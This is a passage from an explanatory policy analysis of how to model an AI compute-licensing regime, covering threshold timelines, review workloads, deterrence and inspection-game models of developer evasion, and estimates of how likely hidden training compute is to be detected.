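With a fixed threshold of 10^26, the regime can reach its three-year goal only if g is below about 2.15, well under the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Lowering the threshold tenfold doubles T, because in this example it doubles the logarithm. At g = 6, that raises T by only 1.3 years, to 2.6, which is still too short. A threshold that falls threefold each year lasts longer because it offsets part of the gains, so g/3 replaces g in the formula. The authority then keeps its tenfold margin indefinitely at g = 3, and for just over three years at g = 6.

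T is the earliest date at which a developer could legally train a dangerous model without a license. This might not happen then, but many companies could get enough chips for a training run at the threshold, and each further year of progress reduces the number they need.

The answer is also sensitive to D, which nobody knows. If the true value is lower than the estimate by a factor of g, the threshold fails exactly one year sooner. At g = 3, a modeler who takes D to be 10^27 when it is really 3.3 × 10^26 will expect the threshold to last 2.1 years instead of 1.1. Kaplan says that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high, so anyone who estimated D from them probably set it too high as well.

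### How many licenses the authority would handle

The same timeline determines the authority's workload. Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by estimating the size of each year's largest training run, distributing the year's other models below it in the proportions seen since 2010, and counting those above the threshold. Its median scenario extends past trends. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints and investment levels off, while in the aggressive one, investors become convinced that widespread automation is close.

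The counts in the table run to the start of each year. The last two columns come from simple arithmetic on Epoch AI's figures, which assumes one license per model and a 60-day review.

| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | New models per year, on average | Reviews open at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 10 | 61 | 17 | 3 |
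| Median | $200 billion | 30 | 235 | 68 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 80 | 528 | 149 | 25 |

Three open reviews would occupy a small office, but twenty-five would need a large one, staffed by people with skills that AI companies pay a great deal for. If the authority could finish only 40 reviews a year and received 68 applications, it would end the first year 28 reviews behind, and a developer applying then would wait more than eight months for its review to begin. The example regime didn't specify the review time, but a modeler can now calculate it from the timeline and staff size. It matters because a long wait gives developers a reason to avoid applying.

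Epoch AI published these projections in May 2025, and Kaplan's figures suggest that they are too high for this threshold. If outsiders have overestimated training compute, fewer models will cross 10^26 than Epoch AI expected. The authority would have less work, but only because more of the capable models would fall below the threshold.

For lower thresholds, by contrast, the projected counts are too low, because Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or set a new record. When it published, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, and it considered only 156 of them notable. A modeler testing the falling threshold should therefore raise the projected counts. Epoch AI also treats a base model and the versions that its developer later trains from it as one model. That suits the example regime, which adds all later training to the original total,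 but an authority that required a new application for every major update would have far more applications to review.

### Why one best guess is not enough

The fixed 10^26 threshold fails before the deadline in two of the three timelines. The average of its three values of T is still 3.02 years, just past the deadline, because the threshold lasts so long in the third. The average alone would therefore make the regime appear to work. A modeler needs to run the rules on each timeline separately and record how often, and under what conditions, they fail.

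The inputs shouldn't vary independently. Rapid progress attracts investors, so a timeline with high efficiency gains should usually have large budgets too. Epoch AI built its aggressive scenario this way, then checked whether the total electricity needed for all the projected training runs was plausible. It was implausibly high in the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch AI reduced the investment figures. It also compared its assumptions with forecasts from 13 of its staff.

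Efficiency gains may themselves speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models. A spread of timelines should therefore include some in which g rises. If g is 3 in the first year and 6 after that, the example threshold lasts about 1.7 years. A lasting doubling in the pace of research, like the one METR found at Anthropic, would square g rather than double it. A g of 3 would become 9, and the threshold would last about a year.

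Forecasters who follow the same evidence still disagree by years. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated one new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the prediction much too conservative. But the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and November's figure of up to 27 hours, though measured on harder tasks, is close to the January prediction.

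The METR report on Anthropic widened the range further. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects runaway AI progress in 2027. The magazine found that most others in the AI safety community think the extreme risks are a few years away. Outside that community, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies are making rapid progress toward automating AI research, but consider it less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities.

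In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said a plan is bad if it fails either when that happens or when it doesn't. That is a sensible standard for a licensing regime too. A three-year goal is too slow if the dangerous capability arrives next year. If it arrives in ten years, a regime built for an emergency will have delayed harmless projects for most of a decade.

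### How the rules change the timeline

So far the timeline has been an input that the regime does not affect. A real regime would change it, since some proposals are meant to slow AI development. In the formula, halving the pace of algorithmic progress halves ln(g) and doubles T. With g = 3 before the slowdown, the example threshold would last 4.2 years instead of 2.1, so a regime that slowed research enough would stay useful for longer.

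The size of the effect depends on the rule. If a new generation of models arrives every six months, a 90-day wait under Amodei's proposed speed limit covers half of each cycle. If each new model makes research 20% faster, the developer loses about 8% of its research speed. If each new model doubles the speed, the developer loses 25%. The wait therefore slows research more when AI contributes more to it.

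There is little evidence for setting these numbers. Anthropic says it postponed the start of its next major training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. The post also quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Both cases concern voluntary delay by one company, so neither shows how much a legal requirement would slow the whole industry.

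Rules can also redirect progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that developers would respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, a later stage that raises capability without changing the loss. In the figures given by IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A compute threshold could similarly encourage developers to put more effort into efficiency. If that raised g from 3 to 5, the example threshold would last 1.4 years instead of 2.1.

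International agreements could have the largest effect on the timeline. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automatic, and the world delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the deal but does not predict it. It does present the events that follow the deal as predictions, so a modeler can use the scenario to study which parts of the deal produce the ten-year delay.

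A national regime would slow only the developers that obey it. Companies abroad would keep improving their algorithms, and some of their methods would leak or appear in published papers, so g should fall by less than the slowdown at licensed companies. A covert project short of chips would also progress more slowly, which affects how long inspectors have to find it. The simplest way to handle these effects is to run each timeline twice, once with g unchanged by the rules and once with an assumed effect. If the regime meets its goal only in the second run, its success depends on a slowdown that nobody has yet measured.

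## Modelling whether a developer complies or evades

For about 15 months of the example timeline, the largest developers could build a dangerous model, but only by crossing the licensing threshold. During that time, the regime meets its goal only if every developer able to build the model either gets a license or doesn't build it. A modeler therefore needs a rule for when a developer would evade instead.

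### Types of evasion

A developer can restructure its work, often legally, so that less compute counts toward a regulatory threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much several techniques reduce training compute. Building a new model from an existing one can cut it by up to a factor of ten. Enlarging a trained model instead of starting over cuts it by 20 to 76%. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute when the model runs usually lets a developer train with about a hundredth of the compute. These estimates are rough, because most of the underlying experiments had other purposes.

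A modeler can represent all of this with a saving factor, s, which divides the compute that the dangerous capability requires. The date when a fixed threshold stops working becomes

T = ln(D/(sC)) / ln(g).

In the example, with g = 3, a saving factor of 2 cuts the time the threshold lasts from 2.1 years to about 1.5. A factor of 10 uses up the whole margin, so the threshold fails on the first day. This is the extreme case, since the developer would need a strong model to build on. The example regime still does not prevent it, because it counts all later training of the same model but not the training of any other model that contributed.

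*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists being hard to circumvent as an advantage of a compute trigger, whereas *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats model reuse and run-time compute as gaps in it. Both can be right, because it is hard for a developer to hide a large training run but much easier to use a smaller one instead.

A developer can also move abroad. To include this, the modeler gives each developer a location and each country its own rules, detection probability and penalty, and charges a one-time cost for relocating. The home country keeps some influence if the developer still needs its customers or chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining the regime. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*,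 would have American cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute. A cloud company can cut off a customer's access at any time, which a chip seller cannot do after a sale. Egan and Heim concede that the scheme would need other countries to adopt similar standards to work in the long run, so in a model the cost of relocating depends on how many countries take part.

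Hiding a run that needs a license is plainly illegal. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval rules for AI modeled on aviation and medicine, rates hidden training as a "shallow" enforcement problem, meaning one that regulators can readily solve, because few data centers are large enough and the spending is conspicuous. That judgment fits today's dangerous run, which takes 290,000 H100-equivalents, better than a later one. At g = 3, the same capability would take about 32,000 chips two years from now. In a model, the probability of detection should therefore fall as the necessary run shrinks.

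Misreporting test results is harder to grade. *Certified Safe* calls it "blurry," because an agency can repeat a sample of the tests but knows much less about AI models than aviation officials know about aircraft. Its main precedent is Volkswagen, which installed devices in 11 million diesel vehicles to lower their emissions during laboratory tests. As with compute, a modeler has to store the true danger separately from the reported one, and let the agency see only the report and the results of its own tests. The example regime's goal concerns unlicensed runs, so the modeler also has to treat a license won with false results as void, or the developer's evasion would not count as a failure.

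Finally, a developer can keep a model internal. This is legal if the law requires permission only for release. If the law also covers internal use, a developer could still secretly copy a model after a supervised training run and let its own engineers use it. *Certified Safe* grades this as "deep," its label for problems that need much more work. A modeler can represent internal use by splitting the developer's gain into revenue from customers and the model's value to the developer's own research. The research value grows as AI contributes more to AI research, so a rule that covers only release becomes less effective over time.

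### The deterrence model

The usual starting point for modeling the choice is the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. A developer's version of that comparison needs four quantities. G is what the developer gains by evading the rules undetected, compared with complying. K is the extra cost of evading, such as relocation or secrecy. F is the penalty, and q is the detection probability. The developer evades if

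(1 − q)G − K − qF > 0.

The first term is the gain multiplied by the chance of keeping it. The developer pays K whether or not anyone finds out, and pays F only if someone does. Setting the expression to zero and solving for q gives the break-even detection probability:

q* = (G − K) / (G + F).

Evasion pays if the real detection probability is below q*. The table uses an extra cost of $100 million throughout and compares the example's $2 billion penalty with a $1 million penalty like California's maximum for a violation.

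| Gain from evading | Penalty | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million | 0.80 |
| $500 million | $2 billion | 0.16 |
| $2 billion | $1 million | 0.95 |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | 0.475 |

The $1 million penalty has almost no effect. Without it, the first row would still be 0.80, because the deterrence comes from the prospect of losing the $500 million.

That assumes a developer loses its whole gain when officials catch it. But Volkswagen had already sold its cars when it was caught, and an AI company might have used what it learned from the illegal model to improve its next one, which officials could not undo. If the developer keeps everything, the break-even probability of detection becomes (G − K)/F. For a $500 million gain and a $2 billion penalty, it rises only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.20. With a $1 million penalty, even certain detection would not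 deter the developer.

Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the punishment does. One reason, in the formula, is that a developer loses G as well as F when officials catch it, so raising q by a tenth reduces its expected gain from evading more than raising F by a tenth does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that, for data protection in India, the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. In its illustration, a company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying and risks 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation, so a 2.9% chance of punishment is enough to make it comply. An AI licensing regime would need a much higher chance of punishment, because the gain from evading is much larger in proportion to the penalty.

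The length of the review also affects G. Suppose the $500 million is the value of skipping a ten-month wait, at $50 million a month. If the agency hired enough staff to cut the wait to four months, the gain would fall to $200 million and the break-even would fall from 0.16 to about 0.05. Hiring reviewers could therefore deter evasion as effectively as hiring inspectors.

A cost that a developer is sure to pay deters evasion more than one it might escape. Suppose a developer that stays outside the regime loses access to chips worth $300 million to it. If it loses access only after officials catch it, the loss works like a larger penalty and lowers the break-even from 0.16 to 0.14. If it loses access as soon as it declines to join, the loss works like an increase in K and lowers the break-even to 0.04.

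Developers differ, so a modeler should apply the formula to a range of them. Solving it for the gain, G, shows that a developer evades if G is greater than (K + qF)/(1 − q). With a 30% detection probability and the example's other figures, that threshold is $1 billion. The modeler can then estimate how many developers stand to gain more than $1 billion instead of guessing how likely an attempt is. Rivalry between states would add to that number, because a government might reward a company for giving it a lead.

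### The inspection game

In the deterrence model, q is fixed, but inspectors respond to what they expect developers to do, so the inspection game adds them as a second player. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) set out the standard version, which is easy to apply to the example.

A developer that evades makes $400 million, the gain minus the extra cost, if it isn't inspected, and loses $2.1 billion if an inspection catches it. A developer that complies gets zero. Suppose also that an inspection costs the agency $10 million, always finds any violation, and is worth $100 million to the agency when it finds one. If every developer complied, the agency would save money by not inspecting. Developers would then start to evade, the agency would go back to inspecting, and developers would comply again. The only equilibrium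 is mixed, with each side choosing at random with a probability that leaves the other side nothing to gain by changing.

The agency is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the violation rate times $100 million equals $10 million, so the violation rate is 10%. The developer is indifferent between complying and evading when the inspection rate equals q*, or 16%.

If legislators raise the penalty to $4 billion, the inspection rate needed to keep developers indifferent between complying and evading falls to about 9%. The violation rate stays at 10%, because it depends only on the agency's costs and rewards. Expecting a higher penalty to reduce violations is an example of what the political scientist Tsebelis called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating a thinking opponent as if it were part of nature.

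Taken literally, the game implies that legislators should change the agency's incentives. Halving the cost of an inspection, or doubling what the agency gains from a successful one, would halve the violation rate to 5%. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways to pay private regulators of AI companies. Under a bounty, a regulator earns money when it catches an unsafe company. Under the alternative, the government pays every regulator and takes the money back if it discovers wrongdoing that the regulator missed. The bounty is attractive while violations are common, but it pays nothing once companies behave. Under the alternative, a regulator can still lose its payment then, but a separate body has to watch the companies. Incentives are also a concern for the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that badly chosen audit triggers can encourage auditors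 to "churn out" low-quality work.

### When the penalty matters after all

The odd result holds only if the agency can inspect as often as the equilibrium requires. With a $1 million penalty, it would have to inspect 80% of the time. If it could manage only 30%, every developer with a $500 million gain would evade, and raising the penalty would help a great deal, because a penalty of about $833 million lowers the required rate to 30%. Beyond that point, a larger fine only reduces the number of inspections needed.

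It also fails if the agency can commit itself in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector who announces a random inspection rate and then follows it, using a randomizing device that others can check. In the one-round example, an agency that committed to slightly more than 16% would leave developers nothing to gain from evading, so they would all comply. A higher penalty would then be useful because it lowers the rate the agency has to promise. Commitment is hard to sustain, though, because once everyone complies, inspectors will find nothing and a budget office will be tempted to cut them.

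Developers can also count inspections. In von Stengel's game, an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the other player behaves lawfully while any remain and breaks the rules once they run out. Suppose the agency can make only one inspection in three years, and evading in any one year would gain a developer $400 million if undetected or lose it $2.1 billion if caught. Under the game's formula, the agency's best strategy is to inspect with a probability of about 12% in the first year and, if it has not yet used its visit, about 14% in the second and 100% in the third. There is therefore about a 24% chance that the agency uses its visit in the first two years, after which the developer can evade safely.

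An agency would avoid this problem if it decided whether to inspect by a separate random draw each year, with a chance of just over 16% each time. It would make only about half an inspection on average, but it would need a budget flexible enough to pay for three if the draws required them.

Ishikawa and Fontanari found another exception by replacing players who calculate their best move with finite populations of players who copy whoever is doing better. In their model, penalties suppress crime when they are high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and intermediate penalties work worst. When inspectors are very rare, the size of the penalty stops mattering and the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime begins below the level that makes inspection worthwhile, inspectors stop inspecting and crime takes over. This is an uncomfortable result for an AI regime,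 which would begin with a handful of inspectors and few companies, if any, breaking the rules. But the players in this model never reason for themselves, and every simulated population eventually settles on a single behavior, so the direction of the result is more useful than its details.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, conclude from laboratory experiments that punishment works because people reason fewer steps ahead than the game requires. But the game predicts that heavier punishment will not reduce crime, and Rauhut (2009) notes in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that many field studies failed to find a reduction. An AI company with a legal department probably reasons further ahead than a laboratory volunteer. It makes sense to run a licensing model both with a fixed detection probability and with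 inspectors who respond, and to distrust any conclusion that depends on which version is right.

Very large fines can also backfire. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a regulator that audits whether AI companies remove people's data from their models when asked. In the model, raising fines beyond a certain level added little compliance and harmed society out of proportion to the benefit.

### What the simple models leave out

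A company cannot pay more than it has. A startup with $300 million faces an effective penalty of at most $300 million, even if the statute sets a higher one, and its break-even rises from 0.16 to 0.50. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build this limit into an agent-based model. Its 300 simulated firms, which use AI tools but do not develop them, each have capital and can go bankrupt. When the firms could insure against losses from AI errors, the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33. A licensing model could track each developer's capital in the same way and use it to cap the penalty. It should not let developers insure against the penalty, because that would weaken deterrence.

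Reputation, by contrast, discourages evasion. If exposure would cost a developer $1 billion in lost customers and staff, the break-even falls from 0.16 to 0.11, and even with a $1 million penalty it falls from 0.80 to 0.27. *Certified Safe* adds that AI companies need a steady stream of new approvals because competitors overtake their models every year, so a company that cheats risks slower and stricter reviews later. It expects evasion only in extraordinary circumstances. Boeing, which withheld safety information about the 737 MAX from regulators, depended less on frequent approvals of new designs. The argument is persuasive for ordinary commercial models, but weakest for a developer that believes one model would put it permanently ahead, since that developer would care little about later approvals.

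A larger project is more likely to be detected, because more people know about it and could report it. Volkswagen's scheme came to light when an employee disobeyed supervisors and told regulators about the devices. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had paid whistleblowers more than $1 billion by September 2021. In a model, such rewards raise q, and probably K too, since an evader has to pay its staff enough to keep them quiet.

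A developer can also lobby instead of complying or evading. The agent-based model of companies near a legal limit leaves out lobbying and court challenges, with the caveat that either could slow or redirect the process. Suppose a developer has $500 million to gain, a 30% chance of being detected, and an expected loss of $350 million if it evades. It might instead spend $50 million on lobbying for a 20% chance of an exemption worth that $500 million, and come out $50 million ahead on average. Stronger enforcement would push this developer toward lobbying, so a model without lobbying will overrate strict regimes.

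Penalties don't affect honest mistakes in the same way. A developer might plan a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, restart it after a failure, and finish above 10^26. If inspectors also wrongly punished 2% of compliant developers at $2 billion each, complying would have an expected cost of $40 million, and the break-even would rise from 0.16 to about 0.18. Heavy penalties also lead careful companies to stay well below the threshold, and the model should count the harmless projects they give up.

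Companies also copy one another. In He's model, they choose among seven strategies, from exceeding the requirements to ignoring them openly, and tend to adopt whatever earns their competitors the most. Switching off this imitation reduced crowding near the limit only slightly, from 0.413 to 0.405. The design of enforcement mattered more. Under a clear, fixed rule, open violation made up 55.5% of companies' later choices with low penalties and 48.5% with high ones. Keeping the high penalties but varying audits at random and having signs of actual harm trigger a review cut open violation to 31%, without increasing the audit budget. The check for harm accounted for most of that drop, but a licensing regime could not rely on it fully, because the harm the regime exists to prevent might happen only once.

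The order of events can matter when companies imitate each other. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), an evolutionary model of drug companies, found that once an industry has nearly abandoned compliance, restoring it takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have. The paper did not model AI companies, but this finding is a reason to simulate a regime that starts with weak enforcement and strengthens it later. The paper also suggests that AI companies might similarly come to treat fines as a routine business expense if safety testing became too burdensome, and that faster reviews could reward good conduct.

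### Whether permits make compliance cheaper than evasion

Christoph argues that tradable compute permits, random audits and escalating penalties could "make compliance cheaper than evasion" without officials watching every run. The deterrence formula can test this if V, the price of the permits for a run, replaces G. An evader saves V, but if caught must buy the permits and pay the penalty as well. Compliance is therefore cheaper only if the detection probability is higher than (V − K)/(V + F), which is 16% with permits at $500 million and the example's other figures. So the claim is true under some conditions, which the permit system does not guarantee.

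One advantage of permits over a license that officials can refuse is that they reduce what a developer gains by evading. A developer that expects $2 billion from a model and is refused a license could gain the full $2 billion by evading, and the break-even is 0.475. If the developer can buy permits for $500 million, evading saves it only that amount, and the break-even falls to 0.16. The drawback is that the authority can no longer refuse a developer with enough money.

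The risk multiplier gives developers with weak safeguards, whose compliance matters most, a stronger incentive to evade. With the multipliers used earlier, a developer with strong safeguards would pay $400 million for its permits and one with weak safeguards $750 million. Their break-even detection probabilities are 12.5% and 24%, so at a detection probability of 20% the developer with strong safeguards would comply and the one with weak safeguards would evade.

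If a tighter cap on computing raised the cost of permits to $2 billion, the break-even would return to 0.475, so a tighter cap needs better detection. Evasion would partly offset this, because evaders stop buying permits and the price falls. Escalating penalties add little deterrence, because they punish repeat offenders, and a developer pursuing one decisive model needs to succeed only once.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes capping the compute that companies use to run models for consumers and exempting training so as not to harm research. The cap is meant to improve efficiency and would not prevent a dangerous training run, but it would make substituting run-time compute for training more expensive.

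Christoph points out that emissions covered by Europe's carbon market have fallen by about 47%. A carbon market can tolerate some cheating, because a few unreported tons barely change the total. The example regime fails if a single hidden run succeeds, so a permit system that made compliance cheaper for 19 of 20 developers could still miss its goal.

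## Estimating how likely hidden computing is to be found

Hidden training runs leave traces in chip sales, electricity use and the memories of the people who worked on them. The detection probability, q, depends on how many of those traces inspectors can see and how long they have to look. Nobody has measured q for AI, so a modeler has to estimate it from evidence that varies widely in quality.

### Counting chips and tracing their owners

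The most reliable numbers come from chip production, because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Outsiders can therefore estimate how many AI chips exist, which gives an upper limit on how many anyone could be hiding.

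The paper divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored data centers within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored data centers, and finding existing chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight proposals for international agreements focus mostly on the first task. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because it becomes much harder as the compute needed for a violation falls. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began, because nobody could add to the hidden stock afterward.

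The paper bases its rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster on a worldwide total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

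If each of those counted as one H100-equivalent, there would be enough for three of the example's dangerous runs, each of which needs 290,000 today. The bound is still useful because it rules out a secret project on the scale of the largest companies. The biggest real hidden cluster is probably much smaller than the bound, since one owner would have to hold all the missing chips to reach it.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the data centers that house about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large data centers. Knowing the owner is even less useful for a national licensing regime, because the developers best able to train a dangerous model are among the known owners.

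Tracing also works better once investigators have a suspect. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit, mapped the corporate ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny. A model should therefore give ownership records more weight for confirming suspicions than for raising them, especially as Epoch AI thinks most chip smuggling probably goes undetected.

### How the odds fall with size

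Power use and cooling equipment can also reveal a data center. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Satellites can detect the equipment, and an electricity company can see the steady load. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them to check.

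| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Data centers worldwide | Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Not given | Difficult to hide, but inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 above this size | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, unless the owner is hiding it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 above this size | Much harder to distinguish from other buildings |
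| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 above this size | No distinctive outward sign |

The number of suspicious buildings matters because inspectors cannot visit them all. An authority that could check 200 a year, chosen at random, would have a 15% chance of reaching a particular building if there were 1,325, and less than a 1% chance if there were 30,000.

The 10,000 limit comes from a single analysis of satellite images. Its classifier detected every facility above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. Four misses are too few to establish a sharp cutoff, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A gradual decline in detection probability would fit the evidence better than a sudden drop at 10 MW.

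At g = 3, the example's dangerous run stays above 10,000 H100-equivalents for about 3.1 years, just past the regime's three-year deadline. At g = 6, it falls below that size after 1.9 years, so satellites would lose much of their value more than a year before the deadline.

These sizes assume a 100-day run. An evader could use about 79,000 H100-equivalents for a year instead of 290,000 for 100 days, but inspectors would have more time to find the site. A simulation that lets evaders choose a smaller site should also account for this longer exposure.

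Evaders could also divide a run among several sites. Each would be harder to notice, but inspectors would need to find only one. If each of 30 sites had a 0.5% chance of discovery in a given month, the chance of finding at least one that month would be 14%. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that a combination of methods makes it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret. Using ordinary computers is even less promising. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it still used specialized AI chips.

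### Audits and insiders

When a developer owns a registered data center, inspectors know where the chips are but have to find out what the chips are being used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to research, customers and other uses. They consider a basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to mislead the auditors.

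That would be accurate enough to show whether a company had shifted much of its computing away from capabilities research, but it might miss a single secret run. For a company with 5 million H100-equivalents, 6% is 300,000, slightly more than the dangerous run in the example needs.

Cloud companies can also observe developers that rent chips from them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) studies developers that split or modify their work to avoid regulation, and derives a detection method from realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can see. A model could use a higher detection probability for rented chips than for chips the developer owns, provided the cloud company has a reason to report what it finds.

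A simulation can easily include whistleblowers, but their chance of reporting is hard to estimate. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal run has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, and they decide independently. With 100 people, the chance of at least one report is 63%, and with 20 people it is 18%. The 1% is invented, and rewards or legal protection for whistleblowers would raise the actual chance.

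Intelligence agencies may be the best at finding hidden computing, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that public information gives little basis for estimating what they can find. Modelers outside government therefore have to try a wide range of values. A government could run the same model with a better estimate and keep the result to itself.

### How far a covert project could get

The most developed public estimate of hidden computing accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the United States and China each agree to move their chips into data centers that the other can inspect, so the team had to estimate how many chips a government could hold back.

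In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes that the team thinks investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% for a covert project. The low end of the team's 80% interval for unmonitored compute is 0.1%. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, it hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of roughly 200 million worldwide, or about 0.25%.

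The 98.5% figure is much higher than the 78% of chips that Epoch AI traced to their owners. But it depends on both governments cooperating and on investigators having access to chipmakers' customer records. A national authority acting alone would probably do worse.

About 303,000 chips, or 1.5% of today's 20.2 million, would be almost exactly enough for the example's dangerous run. The optimistic 0.1% is about 20,000 chips, and a project with that many would take almost four years to train the dangerous model with today's algorithms. If g is 3 and the project has access to new algorithms, it could wait for better ones and finish in about 2.2 years. The example regime could therefore fail even at the low end of the team's range.

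The team is more reassuring about time because it estimates how long a project would need to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, rather than to train a particular model. It puts this at more than a decade for a project with 1.5% of the world's compute. The compute needed to train the example's model is known, whereas a covert project in the scenario would have to do much of the research itself, which also uses a great deal of compute.

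*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) estimates that ten times less compute would make the intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The calculation assumes that a project cuts its experiments, automated researchers and training runs by the same proportion. Progress slows tenfold at first, then partly recovers as better algorithms get more out of the remaining chips. If the cut came two years before AI could fully automate coding, the slowdown would be closer to fivefold.

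To apply this to other sizes, a modeler can assume that every tenfold cut has the same effect. A project with R times less compute is then R^0.78 times slower, because 10^0.78 is about 6. Suppose the leading company has 10 million H100-equivalents for research and a covert project has 500,000. R is then 20, and the project needs about ten years to match one year of the leader's progress. The ends of the 80% interval give five and 15 years.

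Larsen describes the covert-project model as the team's current best guess and says that many team members had different intuitions about it. The 6% audit error and the sixfold slowdown come from the same small group of researchers, so a modeler who uses both should not treat them as independent evidence.

Critics have questioned the decade-long estimate from both sides. One reader wondered why a covert project would need ten years to do what open developers would otherwise have done in one, given that the plan requires companies to publish their research. The reply was that the project would have far fewer chips, and the plan tries to advance AI mainly through more compute, which is harder to copy than an algorithm. That reply holds only if governments can steer progress this way. Another critic thought the danger was overstated, partly because chips may wear out after about five years.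 A decade-long project would need replacements, and buying them would give inspectors another chance to find it.

A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asked how the model accounts for a radically better, more brain-like design. The reply was that such breakthroughs have rarely worked with much less compute than the leading models use. That is a fair reason to think the risk is small in any one year, but the risk accumulates over time. A hypothetical 2% chance each year would add up to about 18% over ten years.

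Larsen also cites Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection that the plan lets countries build up huge amounts of legal compute under restrictions, which they could quickly redirect to capabilities research if the agreement collapsed. As Mowshowitz notes, the team's answer includes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's data centers. Larsen accepts that limiting compute instead of algorithms would address the objection and be easier to enforce. A simulation that counted only hidden chips would miss the risk from legal compute.

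### From a monthly chance to a total

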